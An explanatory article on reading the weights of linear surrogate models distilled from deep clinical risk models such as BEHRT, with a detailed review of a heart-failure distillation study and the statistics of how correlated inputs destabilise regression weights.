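# Linear surrogates of deep clinical risk models, and whether their weights can be trusted when inputs are correlated

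## What is a linear surrogate, and what can its weights be asked to tell us?

A linear surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the predictions of a complicated one. The complicated model might be a deep neural network that uses a patient's medical record to estimate their chance of developing heart failure. The network has too many interacting parameters for anyone to follow, but people can read the surrogate because it just adds up one number for each diagnosis or drug. Each number is called a weight, or coefficient, and readers tend to take a list of weights as an explanation of the deep model or of the disease. The Alan Turing Institute's *Ridge Regression Surrogates*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques for making AI systems explainable, lists approximating a neural network for medical diagnosis as one use.

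### From a medical record to a prediction

Clinics and hospitals store much of a patient's history as codes, one for each diagnosis and one for each kind of medication. Here, an event is a code that appears in a patient's record. *Risk factor identification for incident heart failure using neural network distillation* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2021) used British records with 1,533 different diagnosis codes and 360 different medication codes. The average patient had about 85 visits with two codes at each, which gives around 170 events in date order. Roughly three quarters of these were medications.

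The simplest way to give such a record to a model is as a multi-hot vector, a list with one entry per type of event, set to 1 if the event ever occurred and 0 if it did not. With the codes above, the list would have 1,893 entries, nearly all of them 0 for any one patient. Ten prescriptions of a drug count the same as one. The vector also omits dates and order, so diabetes followed by a heart attack looks the same as a heart attack followed by diabetes.

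A deep sequence model keeps the order and timing of events, which the vector discards. One example is BEHRT (Li and Rao, 2019), a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It treats an event like a word, a visit like a sentence and the whole record like a document. According to *Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records* (2020), it represents each entry as the sum of four sets of numbers: one for the code, one for the patient's age at the time, one that separates neighbouring visits, and one for the position in the sequence. The output can therefore depend on which illness came first and how many years passed between two of them.

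A deep model's prediction can also depend on combinations of events. A weighted sum adds the same amount for a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water) in every patient who takes one. In a deep model, the same prescription may change the prediction a lot when the record also shows kidney disease, and hardly at all when it doesn't. Giving the weighted sum an extra weight for every pair of 1,893 events would add about 1.8 million weights, too many for anyone to read. Li and Rao trained BEHRT on nearly 1.6 million people to predict 301 conditions. It improved on earlier deep models by 8.0 to 10.8 percentage points of average precision, a measure of how well a model places the patients who fall ill at the top of its ranking.

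### What one weight means in numbers

The usual readable model for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Ex_E$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of the illness, each $x_i$ is the 1 or 0 from the multi-hot vector, each $w_i$ is the weight of that event, $E$ is the number of events, and $b$ is the value of the sum for a patient with none of them. The fraction on the left is the odds. In UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?*, for example, a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The equation uses the logarithm of the odds because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

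When event $i$ goes from absent to present and the other inputs stay the same, the log-odds change by $w_i$. Raising $e$ to the power $w_i$ gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026), a tutorial for anaesthetists, uses a simulated dataset of 400 patients on heart-lung support after cardiac surgery. With chronic kidney disease as the only input, the odds ratio for death is 2.03, which corresponds to a weight of 0.71. This odds ratio raises a 10% risk to 18% (odds of 0.11 become 0.23) and a 60% risk to 75%, so it multiplies the risk by less when the starting risk is higher.

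Sidebotham and Jones then add age, sex and the reason for the heart-lung support to the model. For the same patients, the odds ratio for kidney disease drops to 1.42, a weight of 0.35, which is half what it was. The weight changes because the model now holds these other inputs fixed. Kidney disease is more common in older patients in the simulation, so once age has its own weight, that weight accounts for part of the risk previously attributed to kidney disease. An event's weight therefore depends on which other inputs are in the model.

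### Teacher, student and distillation

Ordinary logistic regression is trained on outcomes, such as whether each patient developed heart failure. In distillation, a simpler model, the student, is trained to reproduce the probabilities that a trained deep model, the teacher, predicts for each patient. The original purpose was to save computing power. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models. A probability carries more information than a yes or no. Two patients who both stayed healthy may have had predicted risks of 2% and 45%, and the student can learn from that difference.

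Students often train on the true outcomes as well. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, recommended a weighted average of the two targets, because a small model usually can't match its teacher exactly and erring toward the right answer helps. This is sensible for prediction, but it makes the student slightly less useful for explaining the teacher, because the outcomes pull the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong. Fidelity, meaning how closely the student's predictions agree with the teacher's for each patient, should be checked separately, because a student can predict illness well and still have mediocre fidelity.

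A linear surrogate is a linear student whose weights someone reads as an explanation, or the linear part of a student that also has other parts, as in Li and colleagues' heart-failure study. It is a global surrogate, meaning that one set of weights applies to all patients. The Alan Turing Institute's *Surrogate Models* contrasts this with local surrogates, which approximate a model only around a specific case. LIME, the best-known local method, makes many altered copies of a single record, collects the deep model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions. Each patient therefore gets a separate set of weights. A global surrogate averages over the differences between patients, so a drug that raises the deep model's prediction in half the patients and lowers it by as much in the other half could end up with a weight near zero.

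### Three readings of the same number

If a surrogate gives a diuretic code a weight of 0.7, it adds 0.7 to the log-odds of every patient who has that code. This describes only the surrogate's own arithmetic, so it holds however correlated the inputs are and however poorly the surrogate imitates the deep model. Reading a weight this way requires only the weight and the units of its input. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, means this kind of transparency when it rates linear models as highly interpretable in *Annexe 2*, though it rates them lower when they have many inputs.

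People usually want to know whether the deep model uses the diuretic code. For a surrogate's weights to show this, the surrogate needs high fidelity and must also rely on the same inputs as the deep model. If the deep model's prediction depends on the diuretic but not on the diagnosis that usually goes with it, a surrogate that puts its weight on the diagnosis instead will still match the deep model on almost every real patient. Catching the error requires changing one code without the other and checking whether both models respond alike. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) complain in their survey, *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, that such testing is often missing, and that without it explanations remain "merely approximations" of how a model decides.

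In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They then divided the model's predictions among the inputs using two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs correctly gave body mass index no credit. The version that keeps them gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with waist size and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues don't regard either result as a mistake. A refused loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response is more interested in relationships in the data than in any particular model.

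The most ambitious reading is that the diuretic, or the condition it was prescribed for, raises a patient's risk. Matching the data isn't enough to support this, since many associations in data are not causal. The event would also have to come before the illness and not be an early sign of it. The model would have to include anything that causes both the event and the illness, such as age or smoking, and it would have to make sense to hold the other inputs fixed. An accurate teacher and a faithful student do not guarantee any of this. *Development and Validation of Daping Orthopedics Operative Risk Scoring System*, which presents a 2026 risk score for elderly people with hip fractures, counts it as an advantage of logistic regression that each coefficient "directly reflects its relative contribution to the outcome". That would be safe to claim about contribution to the score, but a claim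 about the outcome needs the conditions above.

### Two recent cases

Hospitals and researchers still produce such lists of weights. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, Mordiffi, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which inpatients at a Singapore hospital would fall. They reduced 2,539 variables to 325, mostly drugs and diagnoses, and published all 325 weights in order of size. Fainting (code R55) and head injury (S09) top the list. They trained the model directly on patients' records, with no deep teacher, so it is not a surrogate and there is no deep model for its weights to explain. The model is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between fallers and non-fallers, and its weights shift a score toward one side or the other but are not log-odds.

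The other two readings do arise, and Mordiffi and colleagues take some care to distinguish them. They note that a head injury may be the result of an earlier fall or a marker of frailty. Laxatives also rank high, possibly because they indicate trouble getting to the toilet. They warn that the weights are not causal and that correlated inputs can make them unstable. The small number of falls is another reason for caution. The training set had 175 falls for 325 weights, whereas Sidebotham and Jones give a rule of thumb of at least 10 to 15 outcomes per input. That rule is meant for ordinary regression and doesn't carry over directly to the fall model, which included a strong penalty on large weights, but the shortfall is large.

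Lan, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a true case of distillation in *Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation Prediction in Patients with CIED*. They trained a deep network on 27 routine measurements from 124 people with pacemakers, 39 of whom later had symptomless episodes of an irregular heart rhythm. They then distilled the network into a logistic regression with ten inputs and published the whole formula. Each extra millimetre in the diameter of the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, adds 0.407 to the log-odds, an odds ratio of about 1.50. High blood pressure has a weight of −0.572, an odds ratio of about 0.56.

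Both are correct as arithmetic, as long as the units are kept in mind. The weight for blood pressure is numerically larger, but it covers the whole step from no to yes, while the weight for atrial diameter covers a single millimetre. Atrial diameter had a standard deviation of 4.7 mm among these patients, and a difference of that size changes the log-odds by 1.9. Both are less reliable as a description of the network. The student's probabilities correlated with the network's at 0.909 and differed from them by 11.6 percentage points on average, and these figures come from the fifth of the data where the network had performed best, about 25 people.

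Interpreted medically, the weight would mean that high blood pressure protects against the rhythm disorder, which contradicts what cardiologists know. Lan and colleagues call the finding unexpected and suggest that single factors may not be enough to predict the condition. Another possible explanation is chance. In the raw data, 62% of the patients with the disorder had high blood pressure, compared with 71% of those without it, a gap that chance could easily produce in a group this small. Correlation between inputs may also matter, because high blood pressure tends to thicken the wall of the left ventricle, and that thickness is another of the ten inputs, also with a negative weight. We can't tell from the formula how much of the association should be attributed to each.

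### When two codes travel together

Suppose doctors nearly always prescribe a certain drug for a diagnosis, and that among 1,000 patients, 100 have both codes, 896 have neither, and four have just one. Suppose also that having both should add 0.8 to the log-odds. Weights of 0.8 for the diagnosis and 0 for the drug would do this, but so would 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.5 and −0.7, which makes the drug look protective. All three pairs give identical predictions for 996 of the 1,000 patients. The choice between them depends only on the other four, and if one of those four happened to fall ill for an unrelated reason, the fitted weights could change a lot.

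*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of inputs is faithful, stable and complete under collinearity, meaning when inputs move together. Sidebotham and Jones give the traditional advice to keep only one of two highly correlated inputs. This stabilizes the remaining input's weight, but that input now gets the credit for both, so its weight doesn't show which one mattered.

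## How was a deep heart-failure model distilled into one weight per event?

Li and colleagues trained a student model to imitate BEHRT, a deep model that predicts heart failure. Part of the student is a set of nearly 1,900 weights, one for each diagnosis and medication code in the study's records. The researchers hoped these weights would show which events BEHRT's predictions link to heart failure, including some that cardiologists might have missed. What the weights mean depends on how they feed into the rest of the student.

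### The patients

The records run from 1985 to 2015 and come from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of British general-practice records linked to hospital data. The study included 788,880 people aged 16 or over. Their average age was 57, and 63% were women. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the participants to training, 10% to tuning, and 30% (236,586 people) to a validation set for measuring performance.

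About 65,000 of the patients (8.3%) received a first diagnosis of heart failure within six months of the end of their record. That rate is very high for half a year because of how the group built the dataset, which *Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records* describes. For people who developed heart failure, the record includes everything before the first diagnosis, so all of them count as cases within six months, even those who had been in the database for 20 years. For everyone else, the researchers chose a random date, dropped all later events from the input, and made sure that more than six months of records followed that date.

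A predicted risk of 30% applies to this mixture of patients and would be too high for most people on a family doctor's list. A future heart-failure patient's record can also include prescriptions from the last weeks before diagnosis, when the doctor may already have been treating the symptoms.

### The teacher

The teacher model is a probabilistic version of BEHRT with four transformer layers, and it takes up to 256 events per patient. An ordinary network represents each code with an embedding, which is a fixed list of numbers. This version replaces each number with a probability distribution and draws a new value from it on every run, so the same patient gets a slightly different prediction each time. The researchers ran the model 30 times for each patient, using the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

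BEHRT condenses the record into a list of numbers, and the last step, a Gaussian process classifier, turns that list into a probability of heart failure. A Gaussian process fits a smooth surface to data without assuming a particular formula, and its margin of error widens where data are scarce.

In the group's 2020 tests on the same 788,880 patients, this model had an AUROC of 0.941 for heart failure. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed the illness has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model's average precision was 0.625, compared with about 0.083 for guesswork. A variant with fixed embeddings did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.945 and an average precision of 0.650, but the group preferred the probabilistic version because it was less prone to confident mistakes.

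### A student with one linear part

The student has three parts. The first is a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. It processes a patient's events one at a time, forwards and backwards, and updates a running summary at each event. It also takes the patient's age at each event as input. It outputs a single number, the contextual score, which can depend on the order and combinations of events.

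The second part is linear. Its output, the additive score, is a weighted sum of the entries in the multi-hot vector. The third part is another Gaussian process classifier, which takes the two scores and produces the probability. In symbols:

$$u = \text{LSTM}(\text{events in order, with ages}), \qquad a = \sum_{i=1}^{E} c_i e_i, \qquad p = \sigma\big(f(u, a)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the contextual score, $a$ is the additive score, $e_i$ is the multi-hot entry for event $i$, $c_i$ is that event's weight, $f$ is the surface that the Gaussian process fits, and $\sigma$ converts the height of that surface into a probability. Li and colleagues had in mind the conventional statistical distinction between independent predictors and interactions. They intended the additive score to capture what each event contributes by itself, and the contextual score to capture whatever depends on the other events and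 their timing.

This makes $c_i$ harder to interpret than a weight in logistic regression. Suppose a diuretic has a weight of 0.2. In this student, that adds 0.2 to $a$ and not to the log-odds, and the effect on the prediction depends on how steep the surface $f$ is at that patient's position. The same prescription also enters the LSTM and moves $u$ to some new value $u'$. The full effect of adding the event is

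$$f(u',\, a + c_i) - f(u,\, a)$$

and $c_i$ alone doesn't determine it. Raising $e$ to the power $c_i$ therefore doesn't give an odds ratio. Nothing in the design keeps the diuretic's own contribution out of the LSTM either, so $c_i$ may represent only part of it.

Even the meaning of a weight's sign depends on $f$. If the predicted risk fell as $a$ increased, events with positive weights would lower it. The researchers plotted the predicted risk against both scores and found that it rose with each, which justifies interpreting a positive weight as raising the predicted risk of heart failure. Arithmetically, though, a weight describes only an event's contribution to the additive score, not to the student's final prediction.

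### The training objective

The researchers trained all three parts together by minimizing a weighted average of two losses:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{ELBO}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{distill}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The first loss rewards the student for predicting what actually happened to the patients, and the second for agreeing with BEHRT.

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, a standard tool for training models whose weights are probability distributions. The student has such distributions in its linear part and in the LSTM's embeddings. Ideally, training would find the posterior, the exact distribution of the weights given the data, but for a neural network nobody can calculate it. Li (2022), in *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, the doctoral thesis of the study's first author, sets out the usual way around this. One chooses a simpler family of distributions $q(\omega)$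 for the weights $\omega$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The log-probability of the data under the model is a constant, and it equals the ELBO plus the distance from $q$ to the posterior. Raising the ELBO therefore shrinks the distance, even though the distance itself is unknown. Training programs minimize, so the loss is the ELBO with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{ELBO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\big[\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

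The first term is large when the student assigns a low probability to the actual outcomes $Y$ of patients with records $X$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p(\omega)$, in this study a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.374. This term discourages extreme weights that lack good evidence.

The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probability $p_t$ and the student's probability $p_s$:

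$$L_{\text{distill}} = -\big[\,p_t \log p_s + (1-p_t)\log(1-p_s)\,\big]$$

Li and colleagues make two mistakes in their printed version of this formula. They omit the minus sign, and they use the logarithm of the student's output instead of the output itself, which puts one logarithm inside another. They describe the term as a reframing of standard cross-entropy, so they almost certainly meant the version above.

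Apart from the prior term, averaging the two losses is the same as training on a single target halfway between the outcome and the teacher's prediction. For a patient to whom BEHRT gives a 30% risk of heart failure, the student's target is 0.65 if the patient develops it and 0.15 otherwise. If 30 of every 100 such patients develop heart failure, the targets average 0.30, so the outcomes don't pull the student away from BEHRT overall. If BEHRT is wrong and the true figure is 50 in 100, the targets average 0.40, halfway between its prediction and the true rate. The student's weights therefore reflect BEHRT's predictions, partly corrected by the outcomes.

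The researchers combined the two-part loss from *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) with a method for distilling probabilistic models that Korattikara and colleagues had published in 2015. Tang's teacher was BERT, the language model on which BEHRT is based, and the student was a bidirectional LSTM with no linear part. Distillation raised the student's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews from 86.7% to 90.7%. In preliminary trials, Tang and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha = 0$, which leaves out the true labels. They measured agreement by the squared difference between the two models' raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, because this worked slightly better than cross-entropy. Setting $\alpha = 0$ would also have suited a student meant to explain its teacher, because the student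 would have been trained only to match the teacher's outputs and not the true outcomes.

Another part of Tang's method is directly relevant to correlated inputs. For each training sentence, Tang and colleagues generated up to 10 or 20 altered copies by hiding words at random, swapping them for others of the same grammatical type or cutting out short fragments. BERT then scored the copies, and the student trained on those scores as well. Hiding "loved" in "I loved the comedy", for example, lowers BERT's score for a positive review, so the student's training data directly reflect how much that word matters.

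The medical equivalent would be to delete one of two codes that usually occur together and record how BEHRT's prediction changes. Li and colleagues describe no such step. They trained the student model only on the records of 473,394 real patients, which provide little evidence of how BEHRT responds to either code alone.

### How well the student predicted

On the validation set, the distilled student reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.63. Its AUPRC was 2% better than BEHRT's. Li and colleagues also trained the same student on the outcomes alone, and it performed substantially worse than the distilled version. The distilled student's probabilities were also better calibrated than BEHRT's, meaning closer to the actual frequency of heart failure. The student can surpass BEHRT because half of its training signal comes from the outcomes.

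These results compare each model with the outcomes, so they make the student a credible predictor of heart failure in this dataset but don't measure how closely it matches BEHRT. The study's only patient-by-patient comparison of the models covers four people chosen at random.

The results, including the AUROC of 0.94, also measure the student as a whole, so they don't show how well the 1,900 weights would predict without the LSTM. Most of the student's predictive power seems to come from the LSTM. Its contextual score runs from about −9.5 to −4 and separates patients who developed heart failure from the others fairly well. The additive score runs from about 7.5 to 9.5, and the two groups overlap substantially. For patients with a contextual score near −9.5, the predicted risk is low and very certain, and the additive score hardly changes it. Li and colleagues report that the two scores together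 predict more reliably than either by itself, but they give no AUROC for the additive score alone.

Each patient's additive score should be the sum of the weights of their own events, so a patient with no events would score zero. Yet the scores lie in a narrow band far from zero, although some patients have many more events than others. The linear layer probably adds a constant to every score, as such layers usually do, and the published equation leaves it out. A constant would not affect the weights, but it illustrates the researchers' warning that the two scores are not numerically meaningful and matter only through their relation to risk.

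### From weights to a map of diseases

Li and colleagues did not rank diseases by weight alone. They placed each disease on a map with two axes, its weight in the additive score and a second measure, the contextual ratio, which they took from the LSTM. To calculate the ratio, they divided the average contextual score of patients without the disease by the average for patients with it:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{average contextual score without the disease}}{\text{average contextual score with the disease}}$$

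They compare this ratio to a risk ratio in epidemiology, but a risk ratio has the exposed group in the numerator, not the denominator. They don't explain the reversal, though the negative scores seem to account for it. If patients without a disease average −8.0 and patients with it average −6.4, those with the disease have the higher score, and so the higher predicted risk, and the ratio is −8.0/−6.4 = 1.25. With the exposed group in the numerator, it would be 0.8, and the disease would look protective.

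The ratio is also hard to interpret because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, as Celsius temperatures do (20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C). The Gaussian process in this student bases the similarity of two patients on the distance between their scores. Adding 10 to every contextual score would leave those distances unchanged, so the same predictions would still be possible, but the two averages in the example would become 2.0 and 3.6, and the ratio would fall from 1.25 to 0.56. As long as all the scores are negative, a ratio above 1 does correctly indicate a higher average score among patients with the disease. How far it lies above 1 depends on the zero point, so the horizontal distances on the map don't measure the strength of an association.

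The ratios had to account for age, because older people have more diagnoses of every kind and more heart failure. The researchers divided the ages from 45 to 90 into eight bands and grouped patients by their band at the first diagnosis of the disease and their band when the record stops. They calculated a separate ratio for each possible pair of bands, up to 36 in all, and averaged the results. So someone who developed diabetes at 46 and whose record stops at 54 is compared with people of a similar age who have never had diabetes.

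The comparison does not hold other illnesses fixed. People with diabetes are also more likely to have high blood pressure and to take several drugs, and the LSTM uses all of those events. The contextual ratio for diabetes therefore includes the influence of the events that usually accompany it, whereas a weight in a linear model is supposed to isolate the contribution of a single event.

The researchers classed 598 diseases as associated with heart failure because each had a ratio above 1 and a positive weight. Another 379 had a ratio below 1 and a negative weight. They call these "dissociations", meaning that people with the disease have a lower predicted risk. The evidence for this group was weaker, because no disease combined a very low ratio with a very negative weight. The classification has no minimum size for either measure, so a disease with a ratio above 1 counts as an association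 even if its weight is barely above zero.

Together the two groups contain 977 diseases. The records had 1,533 diagnosis codes, so if the map covers all of them, the two measures agree on the direction for 64% of diseases and disagree for 36%. Unrelated measures would agree about half the time. The map may omit some rare diseases that had too few patients, in which case the agreement rate would be higher than 64%.

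Li and colleagues don't interpret diseases in the two quadrants where the weight and the contextual ratio disagree, because they consider the meaning unclear. They suggest that a disease with a ratio above 1 and a negative weight may still be linked to higher risk, but less directly. Correlation could also explain this pattern, since one code of a correlated pair can end up with an inflated weight and the other with a negative one. Patients with the second code would still be sicker than average, so its ratio would be above 1. Correlation could also make agreement misleading, since the first code's inflated weight would match its ratio and place the disease among the associations. The researchers discuss correlation only in an appendix, where they set the concern aside after checking pairs of events and appealing to the prior.

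The study's second method explains predictions for individual patients and does not use the weights directly. It assigns each entry in a patient's record an importance score between 0 and 1, then lowers the scores as far as possible while keeping the student's prediction close to its prediction for the full record. For a patient in their early eighties, it kept many of the diuretic prescriptions and gave others a score near 0. This is a sensible way to shorten a record, but when correlated entries carry the same information, the method can keep one and discard the other, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that an entry was irrelevant.

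### Earlier and later work

Researchers had been distilling clinical networks for several years by 2021. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) used data on 398 patients with acute respiratory failure in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, 80 of whom died within 60 days. The inputs were 109 measurements and background facts from the first four days on a ventilator. The researchers trained several deep networks to predict death. They then trained gradient boosting trees to reproduce the networks' probabilities. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

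Distillation helped the simple model here, as it did in the heart-failure study. Boosted trees trained directly on the outcomes had an AUROC of 0.723, while boosted trees trained to imitate an LSTM reached 0.767, close to the LSTM's own 0.773. The scores varied by about 0.06 from one split of the data to another, so small differences between the methods mean little. The imitating trees were harder to read than a list of weights, because there were up to 100 of them with up to eight endpoints each. Che and colleagues summarized them by scoring the importance of each input. A single decision tree would have been much easier to follow, but its AUROC was only 0.712 when it imitated the same LSTM.

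Their rankings show that closely related inputs can trade places at the top. In the trees that imitated the LSTM, the most important input for predicting death was the first-day change in the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air supplied. In the trees that imitated a denoising autoencoder, it was the first-day oxygenation index, whose formula contains the same two oxygen measurements. The two networks differ, so they may really have relied on different inputs. But a reader who saw only one ranking would get a seemingly definite answer about which measurement matters most.

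The Oxford group has since explained its heart-failure models in other ways. Li's thesis does not list the distillation study among its publications, and the chapter on heart-failure risk factors uses a perturbation method on BEHRT itself, altering the input and observing how the prediction changes. Li does not call the linear student a failure in the thesis, and the change of method doesn't imply that the group considered it one.

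The group returned to distillation in a 2025 preprint, *Development and Validation of a parsimonious AI-Based Risk Score for Mortality*, this time to predict death among people who already have heart failure. They used the records of 373,389 patients to develop a model called SIMPLE-HF. They started with the inputs of MAGGIC, an established risk score, and added illnesses that an explainable transformer had identified as strong predictors. The final model has 11 inputs, including age, body mass index, year of birth and illnesses such as cancers.

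SIMPLE-HF had a C-index of 0.801, compared with 0.735 for a version of MAGGIC adapted to routine records. The C-index is similar to AUROC but also accounts for when each patient died. Distillation here seems to mean carrying over the transformer's choice of inputs, whereas the 2021 student learned from the teacher's probabilities. SIMPLE-HF's 11 inputs are easy for a doctor to collect, but the model is a small neural network, so they don't have one weight each. With so few inputs, the developers could at least test the effect of changing one while holding the others fixed, which would be much more work with 1,900 inputs.

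*A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (Rao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested TRisk, the group's full-size transformer for the same problem, on British and American patients. Its C-index was 0.845 in the British data, so the simpler model appears to be somewhat less accurate, although the two studies used different groups of patients. Rao and colleagues explained TRisk with integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the patient's actual record and credits each event with its share of the total change in the prediction. They applied it directly to TRisk, so their explanation does not depend on how well a student model imitates the transformer.

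## What does correlation between inputs do to the weights?

When two inputs are correlated, it is hard to determine their separate weights, even if the data determine the sum of those weights quite precisely. The algebra for two inputs shows why, and it applies to noise in the data, noise in the deep model's predictions, and any part of the deep model that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Adding patients reduces the effect of noise, but not the effect of the deep model's non-linear parts.

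### Two inputs

Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with correlation $r$, standardised so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A linear model approximates some target $y$ by $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the covariances of the inputs with $y$, which measure how strongly each input varies together with the target. Because the inputs are correlated, each covariance contains part of the other input's weight:

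$$a_1 = c_1 + r\,c_2, \qquad a_2 = c_2 + r\,c_1$$

Solving for the weights gives

$$c_1 = \frac{a_1 - r\,a_2}{1-r^2}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{a_2 - r\,a_1}{1-r^2}$$

When $r$ is close to 1, the numerator is often the difference between two similar numbers, and the denominator is small. With $r = 0.95$, $a_1 = 0.65$ and $a_2 = 0.70$, the weights are −0.15 and 0.85. If the covariance $a_1$ were 0.02 higher, at 0.67, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.65, so the first weight would change sign.

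Adding and subtracting the two solutions shows where the trouble lies:

$$c_1 + c_2 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{1+r}, \qquad c_1 - c_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{1-r}$$

For positively correlated inputs, the divisor in the sum is between 1 and 2, so errors in the covariances don't grow. At $r = 0.94$ the divisor in the difference is only 0.06, which multiplies any error in $a_1 - a_2$ by nearly 17. How the weight is split between the inputs depends on cases where one is high and the other low. There are few of those at this correlation, because $x_1 - x_2$ has a variance of only 0.12, compared with 3.88 for $x_1 + x_2$.

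### Sampling noise

Suppose $y$ really is a weighted sum of the inputs plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ patients, ordinary least squares gives weights with these variances:

$$\text{Var}(c_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-r^2)}, \qquad \text{Var}(c_1+c_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+r)}, \qquad \text{Var}(c_1-c_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-r)}$$

The factor $1/(1-r^2)$ is called the variance inflation factor (VIF). A weight's standard error, which is the typical size of its random error, grows with the square root of the VIF.

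| Correlation $r$ | VIF | Standard error of each weight, compared with $r = 0$ | Standard error of the difference, compared with that of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 0.94 | 8.6 | 2.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 times | 14 times |

Cramér's V, a measure of association, ranged from 0.6 to 0.94 among the pairs of events that Li and colleagues found most strongly associated.

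Suppose both true weights are 0.2, with $\sigma = 1$ and 100 patients. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each estimated weight has a standard error of 0.10 and a 2% chance of being negative. At $r = 0.94$, the standard error is 0.29 and the chance is 25%. The sum of the weights, 0.4, has a standard error of only 0.10, because when one weight is too high the other is usually too low. With 10,000 patients at the same correlation, the standard error of each weight falls to 0.03, and a wrong sign becomes extremely unlikely.

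van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, tested this trade-off over a wide range. They simulated data with six inputs, VIFs from 1 to 50 and samples of 100 to 100,000, creating 1,000 datasets for each combination. The true value of the weight they tracked was 2. At a VIF of 50, their estimates missed it by 0.99 on average with 100 observations and by 0.03 with 100,000. The formula above predicts 1.02 and 0.03. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true weight about 95% of the time at every VIF, so the intervals became wider but remained honest.

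They also counted how many confidence intervals fell entirely within 0.189 of the true weight. None did once the VIF reached about 3 with 1,000 observations, 15 with 5,000, or 30 with 10,000. In all three cases, the sample size divided by the VIF is about 333. This quotient works as an effective sample size, which is why van der Lubbe and colleagues object to fixed limits such as "a VIF above 10 is a problem". At a VIF of 10, 100 observations are equivalent to 10 with uncorrelated inputs, while 100,000 are equivalent to 10,000.

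In a small study, an input's weight can have the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome. *When suppressor effects may reflect multicollinearity artifacts* describes an analysis of clay-pigeon shooters in which years of training correlated with shooting scores at +0.650 but had a weight of −2.12 in a model that also included age. The paper attributes the reversal to the close relationship between age and training, which gave a VIF above 10, rather than to any harm from training.

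### More than two inputs

With many inputs, the variance of weight $j$ is

$$\text{Var}(c_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-R_j^2)}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of input $j$'s variance that a linear model can predict from all the other inputs together. The VIF is $1/(1-R_j^2)$. With two inputs $R_j^2$ is just $r^2$. With more, an input can have a high VIF without being strongly correlated with any single other input, so a check of pairs can miss it.

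For example, researchers who study chemical marks on DNA often adjust for the proportions of six cell types in each blood sample. These should add up to 1, so any five of them determine the sixth. *In Epigenomic Studies, Including Cell-Type Adjustments in Regression Models Can Introduce Multicollinearity* reports that including all six inflated the standard errors and changed the direction of some associations. Statistical software normally warns users about an exact dependence between inputs. Here, measurement error often made the estimated proportions add up to slightly more than 1, so the dependence was only approximate and no warning appeared.

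The number of correlated inputs matters less than the VIF. In van der Lubbe and colleagues' simulations, six and 20 correlated inputs gave about the same results when the VIF was the same.

### Why the predictions hardly change

Suppose one model gives two standardized inputs weights of 0.2 and 0.2, and a second model gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.1. The models' predictions differ by $0.3(x_1 - x_2)$. If the inputs have a correlation of $r = 0.94$, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the first model's predictions. The two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.97, even though the second input looks harmful in the first model and protective in the second.

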